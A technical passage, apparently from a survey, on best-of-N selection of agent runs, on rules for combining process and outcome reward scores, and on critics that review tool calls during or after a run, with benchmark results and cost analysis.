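In best-of-N selection, the agent makes N separate attempts at a task, a model scores each run, and the user gets the result of the highest-scoring one. Choosing a run at random succeeds as often as the agent's average attempt, so a score is useful only if choosing by it succeeds more often. The highest success rate any selection method can reach is the share of tasks on which at least one of the N runs succeeds, often written pass@N.

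If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

An agent that succeeds one time in five has an 83% chance of producing at least one good run in eight attempts. But on average fewer than two of the eight runs will be good, so the score has to be accurate enough to identify them.

Majority voting picks the most common final answer and takes less compute than scoring runs with a critic. It works only when answers are easy to compare, and it fails when the agent keeps making the same mistake.

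Best-of-N selection is easier on a benchmark than in real use. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, point out that it needs N separate copies of the environment, while an agent working on somebody's computer has only one. Looking up the museum's ticket price eight times is harmless, but eight attempts at booking the trip could leave the teacher with eight bookings. Selection also can't improve any of the runs, because it happens after they finish.

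### Combining step scores

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives each run one score, so ranking the runs is simple. A process reward model (PRM) gives a score for each step, and developers need a rule for combining them. If $p_t$ is the score of step $t$ in a run with $T$ steps, the usual rules are the minimum, the product, the mean and the maximum:

$$\min_t p_t, \qquad \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad \max_t p_t$$

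These rules can disagree completely. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at pricing the museum trip, and a PRM gives the steps these invented scores:

| Run | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: guesses the price, multiplies, finishes | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.49** | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B: takes a slow but sound route | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | **0.75** | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
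| C: makes one doubtful search | 0.90, 0.50, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.36 | **0.80** | 0.90 |
| D: starts with the wrong museum, then recovers | 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.57 | **0.98** |

The product shrinks with every extra step, so it favours the short run A, in which the agent made up the price. The minimum favours B because B has no weak step. C's one doubtful search lowers its mean only slightly, and D's maximum depends only on its excellent last step.

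The best rule for combining step scores depends on whether a mistake is fatal. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), a study of mathematics, uses the minimum step score because one wrong line invalidates a proof. The maximum did badly in its tests. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) gives the case for the maximum, that a solution may need only one decisive step. An agent can recover from a bad search, so the minimum may be too harsh for research tasks, but it makes more sense when a single step could send a payment to the wrong person.

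Zhao and colleagues use a different rule for their scientific critic. They add up the step scores and subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for each step:

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t - \lambda T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - \lambda)$$

A step therefore raises the run's score only if it scores above $\lambda$. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), which deals with coding agents, avoids the problem by scoring the finished run once against a list of criteria. That score still reflects how the agent worked, so two runs with the same result can score differently.

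Outside tool use, the choice of rule often makes little difference. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), scoring a mathematical solution by its last step or by the product of its step scores gave average results within 1 percentage point of each other for all three models tested. *Grounding the Score* (2026) reports that its gains on problems with images were largely the same under several rules. In ToolComp, which tests tool use, the choice of rule made a large difference.

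### ToolComp's comparison

Nath and colleagues took their training data from the correction loop, in which GPT-4o replaced a small Llama model's faulty steps. They trained the process reward model (PRM) on 14,932 disputed steps, each paired with its correction, and the outcome reward model (ORM) on 11,654 pairs of whole runs, one uncorrected and one corrected. Both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with an added layer that turns the model's internal state into a score.

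To test them, the researchers had an agent attempt each ToolComp question 50 times and discarded the runs without a final answer. They then ranked random sets of 30 attempts and averaged the results over 500 draws. They did this for the original Llama model and for a version fine-tuned on the corrected runs. The table shows how often the top-ranked run had the right answer:

| Agent | ORM | PRM |
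|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.89% | 42.65% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | About 49% | 60.25% |

The paper calls these differences improvements of "19%" and "11%", but they are percentage points. In relative terms, the PRM picked a right answer 79% more often than the ORM on the original model's runs. On the fine-tuned model's runs, it came close to the pass@30 ceiling.

The PRM also led when both models had only 10%, 25% or 50% of the training data. Its lead was largest on questions that took human annotators 9 to 12 steps, though there were only 62 of these.

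ORMs normally learn from right and wrong final answers, but Nath and colleagues trained theirs using the original version of any run the critic had changed as a bad example. A run that found the right answer after a clumsy search would have counted as a failure if the critic had corrected the search. The ORM therefore learned to score corrected runs higher, which isn't quite the same as recognizing successful ones. A conventional ORM might have done better, but the researchers didn't train one.

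### Why only the maximum worked

The PRM's advantage also depends on the rule for combining its scores. Nath and colleagues tried four rules on the fine-tuned model's runs:

| Rule | Top-ranked run correct |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 60.25% |
| Mean | 25.74% |
| Minimum | 23.68% |
| Product | 23.06% |

The PRM did much better than this ORM with the maximum rule, but more than 20 percentage points worse with each of the other three rules. The experiment therefore doesn't show that step scores are generally better for choosing runs.

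The researchers explain that the minimum and the mean penalize runs in which the agent made a mistake and recovered, while the product favours short runs. This is plausible, but it may not fully explain the results, since a single mistake usually lowers the mean only slightly. The training data may also have contributed. The PRM was trained only on disputed steps and their corrections, and the history before each step had always been corrected. In the test, many steps follow uncorrected mistakes. If the PRM's scores for such steps are unreliable, every rule that uses all the scores will choose less well.

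Nath and colleagues chose the learning rate on separate data but compared the rules and types of step label on ToolComp. This gave the PRM several chances to score well on the test questions, while the ORM involved no equivalent choices. Luck could therefore add a few points to the PRM's score, especially as the published error bars cover only variation in which runs were drawn, not in which questions were in the benchmark. But luck couldn't plausibly explain the gap of more than 34 points between the maximum and the next-best rule.

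The bigger problem is that a developer has to choose the rule for combining step scores before knowing the answers. Earlier mathematics results would have suggested a different rule. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), for example, found that using the minimum step score worked well for best-of-N selection. ToolComp would be stronger evidence for the maximum if the researchers had chosen that rule on one set of questions and confirmed it on another.

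In the runs that the PRM selected, the highest-scoring step tended to come late. A late step comes after most of the run, and the last one contains the answer. Using the highest step score may therefore work partly because it turns the PRM into a kind of outcome scorer. This is an inference that Nath and colleagues didn't test, though they could have by scoring each run on its last step alone.

Evidence from mathematics is mixed on whether to judge a run by its last step's score alone. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) found that this worked better than taking the minimum or product of the step scores, and notes that it effectively uses the PRM as an ORM. The PRM still beat an actual ORM, so learning from steps may have made it a better judge of outcomes. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, the last step's score did poorly for PRMs trained on human step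 labels, but better when the training labels came from outcomes. ToolComp's labels are judgements of individual steps, so the last step's score alone might not have matched the maximum.

### Labels for whole steps and for their parts

Nath and colleagues also tested whether separate labels for the thought, the action and the action input help to train a PRM. They compared one score per step with separate scores for its parts, both with and without the observation:

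| What the PRM scores | With observation | Without observation |
|---|---|---|
| The whole step | 60.25% | 55.43% |
| Each part of the step | 49.48% | 45.70% |

Scoring whole steps was better by about 10 points. Adding the observation helped by 4 to 5 points.

The researchers suggest that labels for the parts of a step are noisy and too restrictive, so the PRM learns more about what makes a step good from a single label. Another possibility is that the maximum suits whole steps better. If they also used it with part scores, a run could win because of one excellent part, such as an obviously sensible choice of tool, even if the input was wrong. Either way, a label that helps a person locate an error isn't necessarily the best one for training a model.

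### Combining outcome and step verdicts

AgentProcessBench offers newer evidence from general-purpose critics. Fan and colleagues had critics choose among eight runs for each question from GAIA. They compared four methods:

- **Outcome verdict.** Take the first run that the critic considers successful.
- **Number of correct steps.** Take the run with the most steps labelled +1.
- **Share of correct steps.** Take the run with the highest proportion of steps labelled +1.
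- **Two-stage selection.** Use the outcome verdict to narrow down the runs, then use the step labels to choose among them.

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Critic | Number of correct steps | Share of correct steps | Outcome verdict | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 41.5 | 47.2 | 37.7 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 45.3 | 49.1 | 35.9 | 50.9 |
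| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.7 | 45.3 | 47.2 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 50.9 | 54.7 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 49.1 | 54.7 | 56.6 | 58.5 |

Majority voting got 49.1%, and at least one of the eight runs was correct for 77.4% of the questions.

The outcome verdict worked better than either step measure alone for the three stronger critics. The two Qwen critics did better with step labels, mainly because their outcome verdicts were poor. Adding step labels to the outcome verdict helped all five critics, but only three of them then beat majority voting, which doesn't need a critic.

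Choosing the run with the highest share of steps judged correct always worked better than choosing the one with the highest number. Failed GAIA runs in AgentProcessBench average 7.8 steps, compared with 4.0 for successful ones. Critics tend to approve too many steps, so a long failed run can collect more approvals than a short successful one.

Step and outcome verdicts are worth using together. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that agents often fail because they leave something out or gather too little evidence, and then no step is clearly wrong. An outcome verdict can catch such failures, and step labels can help choose between two runs that both look successful.

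The experiment probably exaggerates how much the step labels add. The outcome verdict is only a yes or no, so several runs may pass, and taking the first of them is arbitrary. Almost any sensible tie-breaker could improve on that, including a vote among the runs that passed. The outcome verdict also isn't independent of the step labels, because the critic is instructed in the benchmark's standard prompt to label every step before judging the result. Even the first method may therefore benefit from step review.

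The differences are also small in absolute terms. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 53, the number of tasks in GAIA's first level. On that basis, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's improvement from 56.6% to 64.2% is four tasks, and Gemini's is one. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) shows how much results on these tasks can vary by chance. A different agent attempted all 53 tasks four times and got 44, 43, 43 and 43 right, but even the two most similar attempts had different outcomes on five tasks.

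### Carrying errors forward

Fan and colleagues also tested the rule that counts later steps as incorrect if they depend on an uncorrected mistake. They repeated the two-stage selection with critics that judged each step independently:

| Critic | Errors carried forward | Steps judged independently |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 58.5% | 52.8% |

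The rule helped two critics and hurt the third, and an example shows how it could do either. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in step 3 of an eight-step run and every later step depends on it. With the rule, only two of the eight steps count as correct, so the run scores 25%. Without it, seven count as correct and the run scores 88%. Carrying the error forward therefore makes bad runs much easier to reject, but if the critic wrongly objects to step 3 of a good run, that run also drops to 25%.

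This fits the researchers' explanation that the rule helps critics that can reliably follow an error's consequences. The rule also makes the share of correct steps behave more like an outcome score, because a run can score well only if the agent avoids lasting mistakes.

There is little evidence for this. If there were 53 questions, the changes amount to a gain of two questions for one critic and losses of seven and three for the others. Changing the instructions for step labels may also have changed the outcome verdicts the critics gave in the same reply.

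### Tests of other reward models in 2026

No study from 2026 appears to have repeated ToolComp's comparison on tool use with a PRM and an ORM trained on the same runs. The closest evidence comes from tests of existing reward models. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, used several of them to choose among eight runs on four benchmarks: BFCL, WebShop, the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, and AgentDojo, a collection of general tool-use tasks. The average success rates were:

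| Method of choosing | Runs by Gemma4-4B | Runs by Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| WildReward-8B | 33.1% | 54.8% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 30.9% | 52.2% |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| Progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| At least one success in eight | 45.4% | 67.5% |

The ThinkPRM models, which learned to check multi-step reasoning, performed at or barely above chance. This result is less encouraging than ToolComp's, but the two aren't directly comparable because the ThinkPRM models had not been trained on these tasks.

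Progress advantage, the method that Oh and colleagues propose, needs no separate reward model. It compares the agent's model with an earlier version from before reinforcement learning:

$$A(s, a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi^{*}$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the earlier one, $a$ is a token (a word or part of a word) and $s$ is everything before it. The constant $\beta$ only sets the scale. A token scores well if training made the model more likely to write it after $s$. The method closed about half the gap between a random choice and the ceiling.

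Averaging these scores over the tokens in each step and then taking the minimum over the steps worked well. This is almost the opposite of ToolComp's maximum, so no single rule seems best for tool use. The researchers picked the best combination for each task, though they report that a fixed one still beat the other methods.

Even a score that beats random choice may not justify generating eight runs. On AgentDojo, for both models, a single run at temperature 0 succeeded more often than the run chosen by progress advantage. On BFCL, the single run and the chosen run did equally well.

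Other studies suggest that a PRM needs to check evidence as well as reasoning. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested three general-purpose PRMs on data analysis. With 16 runs to choose from, ThinkPRM raised accuracy from 32.67% to 40.00%, but none of the three beat majority voting. In one case, an agent's code ran without errors and the agent reported drawing a buffer zone on a map. The PRM approved the step even though the zone wasn't there. The PRMs also penalized useful exploration, such as trying a column name to find out how a file was organized.

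Qiu and colleagues then trained a PRM with 4 billion parameters that can inspect the data itself and has a separate label for mistakes the agent can correct. It improved best-of-N results on both benchmarks they report. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that answer questions from retrieved documents, where general and mathematical PRMs often gave high scores to plausible but invented claims. A PRM trained to check claims against the documents kept improving the results as the number of runs grew to 128. The final answer came from a weighted vote across the runs, where each run's weight was its lowest step score.

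A selection method should also beat the simplest available policy. In *Reward Engine* (2026), a system produced several versions of a piece of work, including one revised with the help of a reward score. Using the reward score to choose among them gave a result of 82.21 on a set of office tasks, compared with 81.10 for always taking the revised version. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.34 to 2.75, so the selection step may have added nothing.

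## Correcting the agent while it works

A critic that reviews steps during a run can help the agent change course before the run fails or a mistaken payment goes through. Choosing among finished runs comes too late to stop the payment and doesn't help when every run has failed. But a critic may also interrupt runs that would have succeeded.

### Before or after the call

A critic that reviews a tool call before it runs can stop a wrong refund but can't see the call's result. Reviewing the call afterwards, as in ToolComp's correction loop, may be too late to prevent the mistake. *ProCeedRL* uses both approaches. Its critic sees a step's result when the software can rewind the environment, and otherwise judges the action alone.

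A critic that reviews several planned actions at once lacks even more information. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, took correct plans for shop requests and AppWorld tasks and made a copy of each with a wrong last action. The software would have accepted these wrong actions, such as exchanging an item for a variant the customer didn't ask for. Six critics then reviewed up to eight actions at a time, none of which had run yet. The table shows how many plans three of them rejected in the shop:

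| Critic | Wrong plans, 1 action | Correct plans, 1 action | Wrong plans, 8 actions | Correct plans, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 9.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.5% | 41.9% | 97.0% | 93.5% |

With eight actions to review, the critics rejected almost everything, although their instructions said that a missing result was not evidence of an error. When the researchers gave Llama the missing results, the gap between its two rejection rates grew from 3.5 to 49 percentage points. The missing results therefore explain most of the problem. All six critics did best when they reviewed one or two actions at a time.

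Judging by the rejection rates, there were only about 31 correct shop plans, but false alarms also rose with the number of actions in the larger AppWorld test. Those tasks were harder to judge even one action at a time, with GPT-5.6 Sol rejecting 53% of the correct actions.

### The loop and its limit

A typical loop for reviewing calls in advance works like this:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
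2. The critic reads the proposal and the history, and accepts or rejects the call.
3. If the critic accepts, the software runs the call and the agent continues from the result.
4. If the critic rejects, the agent receives the reason and proposes again.
5. After a fixed number of rejections, the loop stops.

Without a limit on revision rounds, the critic could keep rejecting the agent's steps forever. More rounds don't always help, either. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allowed between two and five rounds. One agent was most reliable with three and another with four, while token use kept rising with more rounds.

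The developer also has to decide what happens at the limit. Letting the last proposal run is reasonable for a web search, but for a payment the software should hand the decision to a person.

### When false alarms cost more than the errors caught

Let $q$ be the share of proposed actions that are wrong, $r$ the share of wrong actions that the critic rejects and $f$ the share of correct actions that it rejects. If rejecting a wrong action brings an average benefit $b$, rejecting a correct one does average harm $h$, and each review costs $k$, the net value per action is

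$$q\,r\,b - (1-q)\,f\,h - k$$

The benefit $b$ is smaller than the damage the wrong action would have done, because the agent may replace it with another mistake. The harm $h$ includes the extra work and the risk that the agent abandons a good action for a bad one. Leaving aside the cost of the review, the critic is worth having only if

$$\frac{b}{h} > \frac{(1-q)\,f}{q\,r}$$

The test by Xia and colleagues, in which critics judged calls before seeing the results, gives realistic values for $r$ and $f$. If one action in ten is wrong, 100 actions would produce the following:

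| Critic | Errors caught | False alarms | Critic pays off if $b/h$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.3 | 27.0 | 4.3 |

The two critics catch about the same number of errors, but Terra's objections are worthwhile only if catching one error outweighs four false alarms. That is unlikely for web searches, where a bad query wastes one call and a false alarm wastes about as much. For a non-refundable booking, $b$ could easily be a hundred times $h$. So it makes sense to hold back only the calls that change something and let the agent search freely.

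According to *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), even a critic that predicted every failure correctly would raise the agent's success rate by at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because interrupting a run has drawbacks of its own.

### Critics that approve or reject

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) evaluated a critic on planning tasks such as assigning patients to hospital beds. The critic should have been very useful there, because a single action that broke the rules ended the run. A second copy of the agent's model reviewed each action in advance and could approve or reject it.

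The critic didn't improve results for any of the four models, all older ones such as GPT-4o. Average success on the solvable tasks was 23% without it and 19% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Illegal actions ended 67% of the runs without the critic and 66% with it. The share of runs that reached their call limit rose from 0.6% to 15.0%, because every rejected proposal counted toward the limit. Token use rose by a factor of 1.8.

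The critic added little because it was the same model as the agent and read the same history. It couldn't query the current state, and the agents rarely did. The researchers recommend a program that checks each action against the rules, which is a better choice wherever someone can write the rules down.

Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeReAct*, give their critic a narrower job. It blocks calls with syntax errors, unsafe commands or clear violations of the task's requirements, and ignores whether the agent's strategy is good. A second component, the context manager, keeps a summary of what the tool results support and rejects final answers that lack evidence. The critic ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the agents on three models from 2025. The researchers tested them on GAIA and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The table shows the percentage of tasks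 solved in one attempt and the mean cost per run at list prices:

| Benchmark and agent | Agent alone | With critic | With critic and context manager | Cost alone | Cost with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9 | 35.6 | 41.4 | $0.02 | $3.67 |
| GAIA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 54.5 | $0.57 | $5.08 |
| GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 62.6 | $1.70 | $4.85 |
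| SWE-bench, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 37.0 | 43.6 | 44.0 | $0.32 | $2.79 |
| SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9 | 51.3 | 54.1 | $3.55 | $5.38 |
| SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.9 | 66.1 | 65.6 | $3.94 | $3.94 |

Used alone, the critic clearly helped only Qwen on SWE-bench, where it rejected about a third of the agent's actions. Much of its work there was checking syntax, so an ordinary program might have achieved some of the gain with very little compute. On GAIA, most of the improvement came from the context manager.

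Opus's success on GAIA fell by 2.2 points with the critic. Vohra and colleagues write that the critic hurt Opus, but chance is a better explanation. The critic rejected only 0.1% of Opus's actions, and a typical run had ten steps, so there was roughly one rejection per 100 runs, which is unlikely to have caused the whole drop.

The costs are harder to justify. A few very long runs raise the averages, but the median cost for Qwen on GAIA also rose, from 1 cent to 35 cents. Switching to Sonnet without a critic would have solved more GAIA tasks than using Qwen with both components, at less than a sixth of the mean cost.

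The published algorithm also has a flaw that would create false alarms. It runs a call only if the critic approves it with a confidence of at least 0.7, but the prompt tells the critic to prefer approval when its confidence is lower. If an unsure critic follows the prompt and approves a call, the algorithm will block it anyway.

### Training the critic

Saeidi and colleagues trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to judge calls in customer service before they run. The training labels came from larger models that could also see information hidden from the agent, such as the correct actions. The critics then reviewed the work of Qwen3-32B in four areas, three of which were not in their training data:

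| Critic | Success in one attempt | Success in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17.9% | 6.3% |
| Trained, 4 billion parameters | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| Trained, 8 billion parameters | 30.4% | 19.5% |

All three general-purpose critics made the agent worse. The published figures imply that GPT-4.1 rejected 66% of the correct actions, compared with 18% and 15% for the trained critics. The trained critics didn't raise the success rate for a single attempt, but they made the agent more consistent. A shop may value consistency more, since each customer gets only one attempt.

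Saeidi and colleagues also trained agents on successful runs that included the critic's feedback. Adding the critic to the smaller of these agents raised its average success rate in one attempt from 26% to 28%, but lowered the share of tasks it completed in all four attempts from 19% to 14%. For the larger agent, that share rose from 15% to 19%. The critic's effect on consistency therefore depended on the agent, and the larger agent's gain is uncertain because it came mostly from three additional telecom tasks out of 18.

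*The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Critique-Guided Improvement. At each step, the agent proposes five actions. The critic assesses whether each one contributes to the task, is possible and is efficient, then grades it from "excellent" to "very poor" and suggests a revision. The agent reads all five critiques and then writes its final action.

The tests used a simulated shop, school science experiments and crafting tasks from the game Minecraft. The agent was Llama-3-8B, either as released or after training on expert runs. Average scores out of 100 were:

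| Feedback | Agent as released | Agent trained on expert runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 51.7 |
| Numerical scores from a trained model | 23.6 | 56.1 |
| The agent's own critiques | 10.2 | 34.1 |
| Critiques by GPT-4o | 32.3 | 54.0 |
| Critiques by a trained 8B critic | 61.4 | 62.2 |

The trained critic helped the released agent a great deal. It learned from critiques by a stronger model that had seen expert solutions, so it probably gave the agent much knowledge about the tasks. Yang and colleagues write that 350 of the training tasks came from the test set for the science experiments. If these overlap with the tasks used for evaluation, the result is inflated.

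The agent trained on expert runs gained much less, and in the shop every kind of feedback lowered its score. GPT-4o's critiques lowered that score from 76.1 to 55.7. Bad advice can do more harm to an agent that already works well, and this one had also never learned to use critiques. Three rounds of training that included examples of critiques and improved actions raised the average score with the critic to 74.2. The method needs five proposals and five critiques for every action, which would be slow with a large model.

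### The critique or the second chance

An agent that succeeds after a critique might also have succeeded by trying again without one. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a paper on coding agents, therefore recommends comparing interventions with the same number of attempts for each.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, came close to this ideal. They took 1,864 runs by two agents, intervened separately after every step except the last, and let the agent finish each time. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings. They compared four interventions:

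- The agent reflects on its progress.
- A critic checks the work so far.
- A stronger model chooses the next action.
- An adviser gives guidance based on notes about earlier failures.

The critic works in a copy of the environment, where it can inspect the live state of the apps but must not change anything. If it finds a problem, it sends the agent a critique and a corrected next step. Otherwise it sends nothing.

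On AppWorld, all four interventions did harm when they came at a random point in a successful run. The average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, was as high as 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other. Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor to decide when to intervene, using signals such as how uncertain the agent was about its words. They set the monitor's threshold to limit how many successful runs it disturbed.

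The table below shows by how many percentage points the critic improved Gemma-4-31B's results with this monitor. In the first column, the monitor had access to the finished run and could rewind it. In the second, it had to decide during the run.

| Tasks | Critic, after the run | Critic, during the run | Failure notes, during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 2.2 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| ALFWorld, household tasks in text | 5.6 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
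| WebShop | 5.1 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

Guidance based on failure notes did better than the critic on all three benchmarks, even though the critic had access to the live state. This is probably because the guidance contained lessons from other tasks, which the critic couldn't get by inspecting the current one. On AppWorld, a critic's review used about 6,300 tokens, slightly less than one ordinary step by the agent. Most of the additional tokens came from the extra steps the agent took after the review.

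The researchers then subtracted the effect of restarting the agent from the same step without a message, though only for the guidance based on failure notes, not for the critic. On ALFWorld, when the monitor could rewind finished runs, 5.0 points of Gemma's 10.7-point gain remained. For the other agent, Qwen3.6-35B, 17.3 of 25.9 points remained. On AppWorld, restarting accounted for none of Gemma's gain, but it accounted for all of Qwen's 1.1-point gain when the monitor had to decide during the run. Studies that leave out this control may therefore greatly overstate the value of their critics.

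The experiment also suggests that a label can correctly identify a bad step and still be a poor signal for when to intervene. In AppWorld runs that could still be saved, the first step judged incorrect usually came in the last third, but intervening helped most in the middle. Intervening also helped less at steps judged incorrect than at steps judged correct. The agent may already have built too much on a mistake by the time it is visible.

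### Turning corrections into training data

ProCeedRL uses the critic only during training. When the critic gives a step a score of 3 or less out of 10, the software rewinds the environment and the agent takes a revised step. Half of the training runs include such corrections, and the agent works without help in the other half. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful behaviour more likely.

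The method raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on five sets of search questions to 37.3%, compared with 33.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning with a similar amount of computing. But when the researchers rewound about twice as many steps, accuracy fell to 31.1%, lower than without a critic. Revising an action that is already good can make it worse, and the agent may then learn from the worse version.

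A corrected run used 1.8 to 2.5 times as much computing as an ordinary one. On ALFWorld, though, making more independent attempts took about twice as much generated text as correction to solve the same share of tasks. The comparison doesn't include an agent that redoes the rejected steps without a critique, so some of the benefit may come just from redoing them.

Qwen3-8B's success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks rose from 47% to 69% when it reviewed and revised its own steps, more than it did with the much larger DeepSeek-V3 as critic. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, self-criticism lowered the average score. One likely reason for the difference is that Qwen judged each action after seeing its result, while Llama had to judge proposed actions in advance. An agent reviewing its own payments would also have to judge them before making them.
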